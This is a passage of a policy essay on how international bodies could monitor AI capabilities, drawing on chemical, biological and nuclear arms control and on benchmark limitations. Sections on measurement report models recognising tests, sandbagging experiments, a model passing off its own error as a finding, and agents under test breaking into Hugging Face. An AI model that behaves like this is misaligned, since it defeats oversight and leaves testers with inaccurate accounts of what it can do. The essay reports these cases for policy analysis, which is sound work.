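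The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and routinely inspects chemical plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspected state can't refuse, and the inspection can begin 12 hours after notice. The 41-member Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. Yet no member demanded one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The members suspended some of its rights in April 2021, but Russia protected it from stronger action in the UN Security Council.

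The OPCW's work on Syria included a rare attempt by an international body to trace who ordered an attack. In 2018 its members gave it the power to say who was responsible for chemical attacks there. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier, in March 2017. They reasoned that operations of such strategic importance happen only on orders from the high command, though they could not establish the exact chain of command. This reasoning assumes that senior people deliberately choose important military acts, and Erskine and Miller think AI may make that assumption false.

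The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 member states, three full-time support staff and no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff that produced anthrax and smallpox. The rest of the world learned the programme's extent from two scientists who defected, one in 1989 and the other in 1992.

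An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol. Its ambassador objected that the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States was also concerned about companies' proprietary information. A government could object to AI inspections on the same two grounds, that they would expose honest companies' secrets and still miss deliberate violators.

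Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential to such agreements. Their cases fit that view but can't prove it, because inspections have also missed large programmes, as they did in Iraq in the 1980s. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed Biopreparat. In both cases, the decisive information came from people with inside knowledge. The draft in *An International Agreement* accordingly offers whistleblowers legal protection and asylum. A crisis body could adopt a milder version by taking confidential reports from officers who have seen colleagues approve a machine's mistake. It would receive these reports long before a crisis, while it still had time to use them.

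### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Most proposals for an AI monitoring body draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons from it, on subjects from the early history of the atomic bomb to the regulation of power stations. It found that many of these works do not depend on a close resemblance between the technologies. Some borrow concepts, as the theory of deterrence by sabotage borrows from nuclear deterrence. Others find warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The nuclear example also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

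These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they aren't evidence that an AI monitoring body modeled on a nuclear one would work. The review also left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI in military decision support, so it barely covers the uses of AI that matter most in the alert case.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends an International AI Agency, the closest copy of the IAEA. It would promote access to AI, set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would deal only with frontier models, the most powerful of their time. Belfield assumes that these models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that the case for the agency would be much weaker if they did not.

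Critics object that AI is software, which inspectors can't count the way they count centrifuges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector must be as capable as an AI to check its capabilities, a requirement that nuclear inspectors don't face.

Belfield replies that making a model is a physical process, even though the finished model may be intangible. If past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

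Counting chips works for monitoring training but not for monitoring capability. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run could achieve after two years what once took nine times as much computing. Monitors who count chips without testing models will therefore know less and less about what a country's AI can do. A trained model can also run on far fewer chips than its training required, so software in a watch room would hardly show up in such a count.

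Testers do not always have to match the system they test, though. To measure how often a team accepts false alarms, testers only need to know which alarms are false, and they know this because they wrote the scenarios.

Vaynman and Volpe raise another objection, that inspectors can't easily separate military from civilian uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A limit on the size of training runs avoids the problem because it applies whatever the purpose. Hatz also describes a suggestion, taken from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that designers make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. Both measures could help an inspectorate that enforces limits, but they wouldn't show the analysts how a rival uses a model well within those limits.

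Inspection rules may also become outdated quickly. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely apply, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards were also limited and that its model agreement on inspections came about 13 years after its founding. But AI would change several times over such a period. Under the draft in *An International Agreement*, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A body that only publishes measurements could adapt more easily still, because it could run new tests without waiting for a treaty to be renegotiated.

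Governments could afford to pay AI inspectors what leading AI companies pay senior engineers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while those engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Employing that many would cost at most $13 million a year at present rates, and $50 million to $300 million at the companies' rates. By comparison, Belfield expects single training runs to cost billions. It would be harder to persuade governments to pay inspectors more than ministers, or to stop inspectors leaving for companies they had inspected. A crisis body would have less trouble with pay and retention, because it would need psychologists and retired officers as much as engineers.

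Critics also say that states do not agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. Belfield sees a good deal of agreement among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects tests of new models to settle some of the remaining disputes. The historical contrast is also overdrawn, since Hiroshima did not persuade the superpowers to accept the Baruch Plan, and the IAEA was founded only in 1957. A crisis body would need less agreement than a treaty does, because states that disagree about superintelligence may still want to avoid a war started by a false alarm.

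Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA failed, saying that most assessments call it remarkably successful and that 178 states belong to it. Membership shows that states accept the agency but doesn't show that it prevents crises, and its record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran is mixed.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and fears of espionage. This is a more serious weakness for present purposes, because such an agency might still make AI safer in its member countries but could do little to help the United States and China understand each other.

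### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, "breakout time" means how long a state would need to build a weapon once it had decided to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), writing about Iran, explained that lengthening this time is meant to give other states enough warning to organise an effective response, preferably without force. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. If inspectors had discovered an attempt within a month, governments would have had about 11 months to act.

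Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests that for some important changes in AI the equivalent time could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though others might take months. Nobody has measured this, but the draft in *An International Agreement* contains enough figures to estimate one kind of breakout. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose a state hides some chips and runs them at half their top speed. The time it needs to reach the banned size is

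seconds = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 0.5 × 990 × 10¹²)

Reaching the limit would take about four years with 16 chips, about 15 days with 1,600, and about 35 hours with 16,000. The same draft would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to answer it, so a run on 16,000 chips would be over before the first deadline. Crossing the limit would not be dangerous in itself, because the draft sets it below the level at which its proposers expect danger. But by these figures, warning time depends almost entirely on how many chips a state can hide. The proposal says that destroying existing chips and chip factories could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but rejects this as not clearly worth the cost.

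The changes that matter in the alert case could be even faster, because an officer needs only seconds to switch a system from advising to acting. A monitor could not give useful warning of such a switch, and could only report in advance whether a military's rules allow it and who has to approve it.

Brundage raises a second difficulty, which he calls the "last mile" problem. Writing during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Governments disputed whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium it has enriched. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* supports this reading. It notes that Israel's prime minister, announcing the strikes, said Iran could produce a weapon within months or a year but cited no evidence that Iran had decided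 to build one.

A short breakout time can therefore make a crisis worse when the two sides don't know each other's intentions, because it leaves little time to find out. A report that a rival's forces could go on alert within seconds would have the same effect. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors might one day help with the last mile. They could perhaps check a system's settings continuously, but each state would have to trust the auditor not to spy for the other, and even a perfect record of the settings would not reveal a leader's intentions.

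### Four designs compared

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes four kinds of institution, two of which would do some monitoring. A Commission on Frontier AI would be an expert panel like the IPCC. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might check whether countries follow them. The table compares these two with Belfield's agency and the coalition that *An International Agreement* proposes.

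| Proposed body | What it measures | Who inspects | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific evidence on AI's benefits and risks | Nobody; experts assess the evidence | A shared scientific view for governments |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Whether countries adopt safety standards, and possibly what large data centres do | Countries report on themselves, or the organisation audits them | Help with meeting the standards; countries that stay out might lose access to AI or computing power |
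| International AI Agency | Frontier models, companies' safety policies and the largest data centres | National AI safety institutes at first, perhaps the agency's own auditors later | States that don't comply can't import the most advanced chips |
| US–Chinese coalition | The size of training runs, the location and use of chips, and restricted research | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Sanctions, surrender of chips and, as a last resort, pre-emptive action |

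The last three mainly check compliance, and the consequences they attach to a bad report would make states more careful about what they reveal. The coalition attaches the harshest consequences. Its technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and either might use force against a violator, so any other member would have the same reason as Iran to avoid an honest declaration.

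The coalition is also the only design centred on the two leading AI powers, which would make it the most useful in a crisis between them. *An International Agreement* models the coalition's challenge inspections on those for chemical weapons, but the coalition's are weaker. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The coalition's would need the consent of every council member, and the council would begin with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove this veto, but that gives both countries a reason to refuse it.

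Military systems would probably get the lightest scrutiny. The coalition's draft allows less invasive monitoring of sensitive data centres, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, to make the agreement easier to accept. Inspectors would still check that nobody was training a banned model there, but they would have no reason to ask how military software advises a watch officer.

Only the commission would have no rule to enforce, so it best suits a body that tries to explain decisions. It could collect research on how people work with AI under pressure and publish typical error rates without entering command centres. Ho and colleagues warn that politics could distort its findings and that it would have little science to assess. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas experiments on human-machine teams in a crisis are still few and mostly small. A commission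 on this subject would first have to get many more of them done.

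## How well AI capabilities can be measured from outside

Any of these bodies would have to measure AI systems, usually without help from the armed forces that use them. Researchers outside government already measure published models in several ways, but a foreign ministry that relied on only one of their figures could badly misjudge a rival.

### What each instrument measures

The simplest instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone who can use a model can run one and compare the result with those of older models. A benchmark loses its value once the leading models get nearly everything right, and many have faults from the start. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews other people's benchmarks. In one recent round, it verified one of eight, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and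 Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind assumes that every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers look for the values that best fit all available scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an *a* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 164 should score about 60 per cent on it, and one with a capability of 174 about 80 per cent. On a benchmark with the same *a* but a difficulty of 110, both should score above 99 per cent, so easy tests hardly affect the ranking of strong models.

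A single score makes sense if abilities rise together, and Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at maths, coding and writing at the same time. But it can hide differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the whole index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Small gaps between scores are also unreliable. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than Lee did, probably because Epoch recalculates old scores when new results arrive.

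METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people had needed. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. For the best model of early 2025, it was about an hour. The horizon for 80 per cent success was a fifth to a quarter as long.

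If a curve of that shape held for a model with a horizon of eight hours, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but a watch officer needs a success rate closer to 99 per cent than to 50.

Experts can also grade a model's work as they would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. A model's score was the share of an employee's requirements that its work met, and only 100 per cent would have justified handing over the task. The top models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as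 an important finding about those models, a mistake that a test with an answer key might never have exposed.

Outsiders can measure chips and electricity more easily than capabilities, because they don't need to use the model. Suppose satellite images of a data centre's cooling equipment suggest that its servers can draw 100 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the server use 1.25 kilowatts, the building holds 80,000 chips, but if they use 2 kilowatts, it holds 50,000. Analysts would have to find out which chips the owner bought, and they still wouldn't know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

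### Two models that tie on the index

Epoch's results from November 2026 show how much scores from these instruments can differ. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the index. But when Epoch staff graded the models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models in the study met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

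A foreign ministry might know that one rival's staff use a tool based on Fable 5.2 and another's use one based on GPT-6.2 Astra. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 missed 18 requirements in 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35, but a ministry relying on the index alone would conclude that the two staffs receive equally good drafts. If each staff had time to correct 15 faults in a draft with 100 requirements, the staff using Fable 5.2 would act on a draft with three faults left and the staff using GPT-6.2 Astra on one with 20. The hand grading also indicates that the models could not do an analyst's job unsupervised, though their high scores might lead the ministry to assume they could.

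Replacing the index with the hand grades would be a mistake too. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had as many, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 17-point average gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The models also rank in the opposite order on another test.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
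|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work, graded by hand | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx, 206 tasks in 11 fields | 16.4% | 19.3% |

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, which covers work such as chip design, finance and law. If every task counts equally, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about six tasks, which could easily be chance.

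Comparing versions may be the most useful. GPT-6 Astra had also averaged 65 per cent in October. If Epoch kept the same tasks and standards, OpenAI's update raised the model's place on the index without improving its results on this kind of work, while Anthropic's update improved both. A ministry that tracked only the index would see both companies advance and miss this difference.

None of these tasks resembles a watch officer's. Even the broadest work benchmarks use tasks that are easier to isolate than most real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) bases its tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, but Brand and Burnham judged in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that GDPval and two similar tests were too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. A watch officer has to notice that a task exists and find out which incoming reports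 matter before there is anything for a benchmark to score.

### Tools, effort and filters

A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how much work the testers let it do. The Remote Labor Index has AI agents attempt freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. But the newer models also had better agent software, so the rise reflects improvements in both. An army could gain some of the increase by giving an old model better software, without any developer releasing anything.

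A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. In a board-game test, Epoch AI lets each model play eight practice games and two scored ones, and reports the better of the two scores. On a pass-or-fail task, the same rule would give a model that succeeds half the time a score of 75 per cent. This rule is reasonable for measuring a model's best performance, but it would be a poor guide to an alert, where the officer gets only one attempt.

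Safety filters, by contrast, lower scores. Anthropic screened every prompt to Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and flagged prompts never reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answered instead, and Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 70 per cent of the tasks in a test and the weaker model 40 per cent. If the filter sent a fifth of the prompts to the weaker model, a tester who did not check the log would report a score of 64 per cent for Fable 5.

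Kan and colleagues also found that filters lowered the GDPx scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They published a second ranking without the affected fields and argued that either ranking could be called correct. Which one a monitoring body should use depends on what it wants to know. The filtered score describes what an ordinary customer can get, but a military customer may have an agreement that removes the filters.

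Public test questions are a further problem because developers can train models on them or on similar ones. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, compared scores on the public version of GDPval with scores on its own unpublished extension. All five models it lists did worse on the unpublished tasks. Those tasks may simply have been harder, but the models' ranking also changed. Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks, with 78.6 per cent, and first on the unpublished ones, with 65.3 per cent. A monitoring body would need secret questions, and it would have to replace them as developers learned what they were like.

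### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Current models are much more capable and can probably do this better. A model may therefore behave calmly in simulated crises partly because it recognises that they are simulated.

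A model can also underperform, either of its own accord or because someone trained it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team secretly train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably because the altered models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training on a single correct example restored the altered models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

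If states choose which models to submit, a government that wanted to look weaker could hand over a model that performs below its real ability. An international body that could only send the model questions would be unlikely to notice. Retraining might reveal the deception, but the body would need a copy of the model, which few governments or companies would give to an organisation with foreign staff.

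### Models that nobody outside can test

The strongest models are often not for sale. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reserved a version with weaker safeguards, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. A few days earlier, a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof took less than about three days. Most outsiders could learn about the unreleased model from this result but could not test it.

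Public scores therefore set a minimum for what a developer, or a government with special access, can do. Outsiders don't know how far above that minimum they are. Pruet and colleagues add that a government might make important advances in a small data centre that a rival could hardly observe. Neither counting chips nor testing released models would reveal such a project.

### Measuring a country's computing power

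The two national measures that Pruet and colleagues propose would avoid some of these problems, because they describe resources instead of individual models. Pruet and colleagues define the measures but don't specify the data they would require.

A body could estimate National Inference Compute, a country's sustained AI output of a given quality, as

chips in service × share available to run models × output per chip

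A country with a million chips, 60 per cent of them available, could produce 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second if each available chip produced 500. The body could estimate the number of chips from sales records, customs data and satellite images. The share available is harder to estimate, because companies move chips between training and serving customers and seldom publish the split. Output per chip depends on the model and the software, so it can double without any new chips.

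The hardest part to measure is "of a given quality". If one country's best model needs ten times as many tokens as another's to reach an equally good answer, the two countries could produce the same number of tokens while one does ten times as much useful work. The body would have to test the models as well as count the chips, and errors in either would affect its estimate.

Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay in redirecting computing to national purposes. They do so because a country with plenty of scattered commercial computing may get little use from it in a crisis, while a rival's computing is better connected to its armed forces. In an example with invented numbers, country A can produce 300 units of AI output a day but needs 30 days to mobilise, while country B can produce 100 units a day and needs two days. If neither has other computing available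 for the purpose, A's total output overtakes B's only on day 44. A ministry that knew only the daily output of each country would expect A to be ahead from the start.

To estimate this delay, a monitoring body would need to know what emergency powers the government has, what its contracts with cloud companies require, which data centres may handle secret data, and how long it takes to move that data and test the models. Some of the laws are public, but the rest is mostly secret, and only an exercise could establish the actual delay. A rival might mistake such an exercise for preparation for war, so the state would be wise to announce it in advance, as the Vienna Document requires for large military exercises.

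Neither measure would help with the four-minute alert, but both would be more useful to a government that fears a rival is pulling ahead over months.

### How fast AI changes, and how late the figures are

Outsiders can use public data to track several trends in AI. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to an early June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best models whose weights anyone can download match the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

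At these rates, figures go out of date quickly. A figure for the largest data centre that was correct when recorded would be only about 55 per cent of the true figure six months later. The price of AI would fall by nearly half between reports if the body reported once a quarter, as the IAEA does on Iran.

| What changes | How late public figures run |
|---|---|
| Size of data centres | Sometimes ahead of events, because construction is visible for months |
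| Price of AI | A few days, because companies publish their prices |
| Scores of released models | About a week for quick tests, and weeks for long tasks |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Until release, or until someone reveals a result |
| Use by armed forces | Months or years, depending on what officials disclose |

Published grades can lag behind the latest released model. Hong and colleagues published their grades for Fable 5.1 on 26 October, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two weeks later, and Epoch AI took about another week to publish grades for the new version. That is fast, but some tests take longer. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, as a joint project with METR. In one of its largest tasks, an AI worked for 19 days without human help, and the run cost $2,600, according to the 26 June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch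 Brief*. Testers can make several runs at once, but they still have to wait almost three weeks for the results.

Findings about what AI cannot do become outdated fastest. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch has updated its study "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice" to say that leading models now beat the median human player on average. On the video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went in six months from struggling to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. A monitoring body should therefore put an expiry date on any statement that a rival's software can't do something.

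A change in the pace of progress is harder to detect. Linford reported in November that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled. A few unusually good releases can look like a lasting acceleration, and a monitoring body that waited for enough releases to tell the difference would give its warning late. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that tests of existing models are of limited use as a warning unless someone can also look ahead.

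The delay between closed and downloadable models allows a rough forecast of what states will be able to do with AI. If the delay stays the same, any state could download a model that matches today's best at cybersecurity in about half a year and run it on its own computers, where no developer could observe its use. For smaller states without leading AI companies, the delay may be a better indicator of capability than their chip purchases.

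### Measurements that rivals could share

Some measurements would be much safer to exchange than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint work: it might advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared equipment. The paper concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals.

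There are Cold War precedents for technical cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The two countries later jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions, which helped them reach arms control agreements.

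Applied to the measurements in this section, the four risks suggest the following order.

| Measurement | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for running tests, such as effort, tools and number of attempts | Little, because the rules reveal nobody's abilities | Low |
| Scores of models already on sale | Little that it could not learn by buying access | Low |
| Ways to confirm that a tested model is the one in use | Little, if each side can inspect the equipment | Low to moderate |
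| Techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Better performance from its own models | Moderate to high |
| Exact chip inventories and mobilisation plans | Targets, and knowledge of reserves | High |
| Test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Clues to making weapons | High |
| Faults in military software | Knowledge of when and how to attack | High |

Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of weapons-related abilities can leak sensitive information. A monitoring body needs the techniques in the fourth row to avoid underestimating a model, but they are also what a rival would most like to learn. The body could keep them secret and publish only the scores, but then states would have to trust scores they could not reproduce.

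Shared test rules would remove several of the errors described above. If American and Chinese testers used the same effort settings, tools and number of attempts, a difference between their results would be more likely to reflect a difference between the models. Scientists could begin without waiting for their governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country since 2017.

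### From a model to the staff that uses it

The analysts in the alert case need to know how often a team that uses a modified military version of a model goes on alert needlessly, and none of these instruments measures that. The rate depends on what the military changed and which warnings its officers accept. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it.

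An example with invented numbers shows how much uncertainty this adds. Suppose the body has established that a civilian model raises a false alarm in exactly 10 of every 100 quiet situations. The military version might raise from 5 to 20, and officers might catch from a quarter to three-quarters of those false alarms. The team would then go on alert needlessly between about 1 and 15 times in every 100 quiet situations.

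The table applies this to the analysts' original calculation, which started from a 10 per cent chance of attack.

| What the body knows besides the civilian model's rate | Needless alerts per 100 quiet situations | Chance of attack after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.25 to 15 | 40% to 89% |
| Officers catch half of the false alarms | 2.5 to 10 | 50% to 80% |
| The military version also raises 10 false alarms | 2.5 to 7.5 | 57% to 80% |
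| Both | 5 | 67% |

Measuring the civilian model more precisely would not narrow the range in the first row, because the example already treats that measurement as exact. Better benchmarks alone would therefore help the analysts little. They need information about the changes the military made and about how its officers treat the machine's advice.

Staff can't rely on the model to provide the missing check either. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If an officer asked the model to compare its recommendation with a colleague's, it could confidently pick its own even when the colleague's was better, and a second copy of the same model might well repeat the error.

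The body could test volunteer teams, as described earlier, to estimate how many false alarms officers catch, though it would have to assume that the rival's officers behave similarly. The military version is harder to assess because only its owner can test it. The owner could run the body's published test on both versions and report only the difference in false alarms, without revealing what caused it. The body would again have to confirm which model the owner had tested, so joint research on how to do this would be worth starting before any military agreed to report.

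## The bodies that measure AI today, and what states will accept

The closest thing to an international AI monitoring body is a UN panel of 40 experts that assesses AI for all member states. But its founding resolution excludes military matters from its work. Other bodies can test models, mainly civilian ones. Separate talks on military AI produce declarations instead of measurements.

### The UN's scientific panel

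The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the Panel's report. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they write one report that synthesises and analyses existing research, and they can add "thematic briefs" on particular subjects. The resolution gives them no right to test a model, visit a data centre or demand a company's records.

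Governments voted on the list of experts in early 2026. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports a result of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and many American allies voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts is Russian. The 117 votes in favour came from a UN membership of 193, of which 72 states cast no vote. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the Panel despite the American objection.

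The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. In that report, the Panel (2026) notes that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. It also argues that evaluators should assess "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users", not the model alone. The analysts in the alert case need something close to this, because they are asking how a staff and its software behave together. But the Panel adds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that testers can measure.

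The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its report in four months, which is fast for the UN, but parts of it soon went out of date. It gave 45 per cent as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many disciplines. In November, Anthropic reported 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model was allowed tools, so the two scores are hard to compare exactly. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continues, the length will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the two reports.

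Thematic briefs can appear sooner. The first came out on 21 September 2026 and covered an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the brief's main finding, that stopping this incident doesn't show that people can reliably keep control of more capable agents. The UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's conclusions, which helps explain how the Panel could publish about two months after the event. By comparison, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on the Minab strike after nine months.

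### Why the Panel stays out of military AI

The UN General Assembly's resolution confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Negotiators tightened this limit between drafts. A June 2025 draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), said only that the resolution itself focused on the non-military domain, so the Panel might have argued that it could also examine military AI. The July draft extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted that wording almost unchanged.

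The sentence is in the preamble, not among the numbered decisions, so a lawyer might question whether it is binding, but the Panel treats it as if it is. The Panel's first report leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

The Panel therefore can't collect records of false alerts or study the software in a watch room. But it can assess the civilian models on which some military tools are built. It could also review how doctors, pilots and power-station operators respond to a machine's advice when time is short, which would be relevant to automation bias in military officers. The Panel's first report doesn't list this as a subject for future briefs, but the Panel says it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. A government could propose such a brief without reopening the mandate.

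Military AI has its own UN process with the opposite limit. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. The Panel may therefore assess Meta's openly released Llama 3, while the military process covers Defence Llama, a military model that is built on Llama 3 and gets most of its abilities from it. Neither covers both models, but estimating how often a staff goes on alert needlessly would require comparing them.

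The Assembly could change the Panel's terms when it reviews them at the session beginning in September 2027. That review may also decide whether the terms continue at all, so the Panel's supporters would take a risk by asking to add military work. States that insisted on a tighter limit in 2025 are also unlikely to drop it two years later.

### Bodies with more access to models

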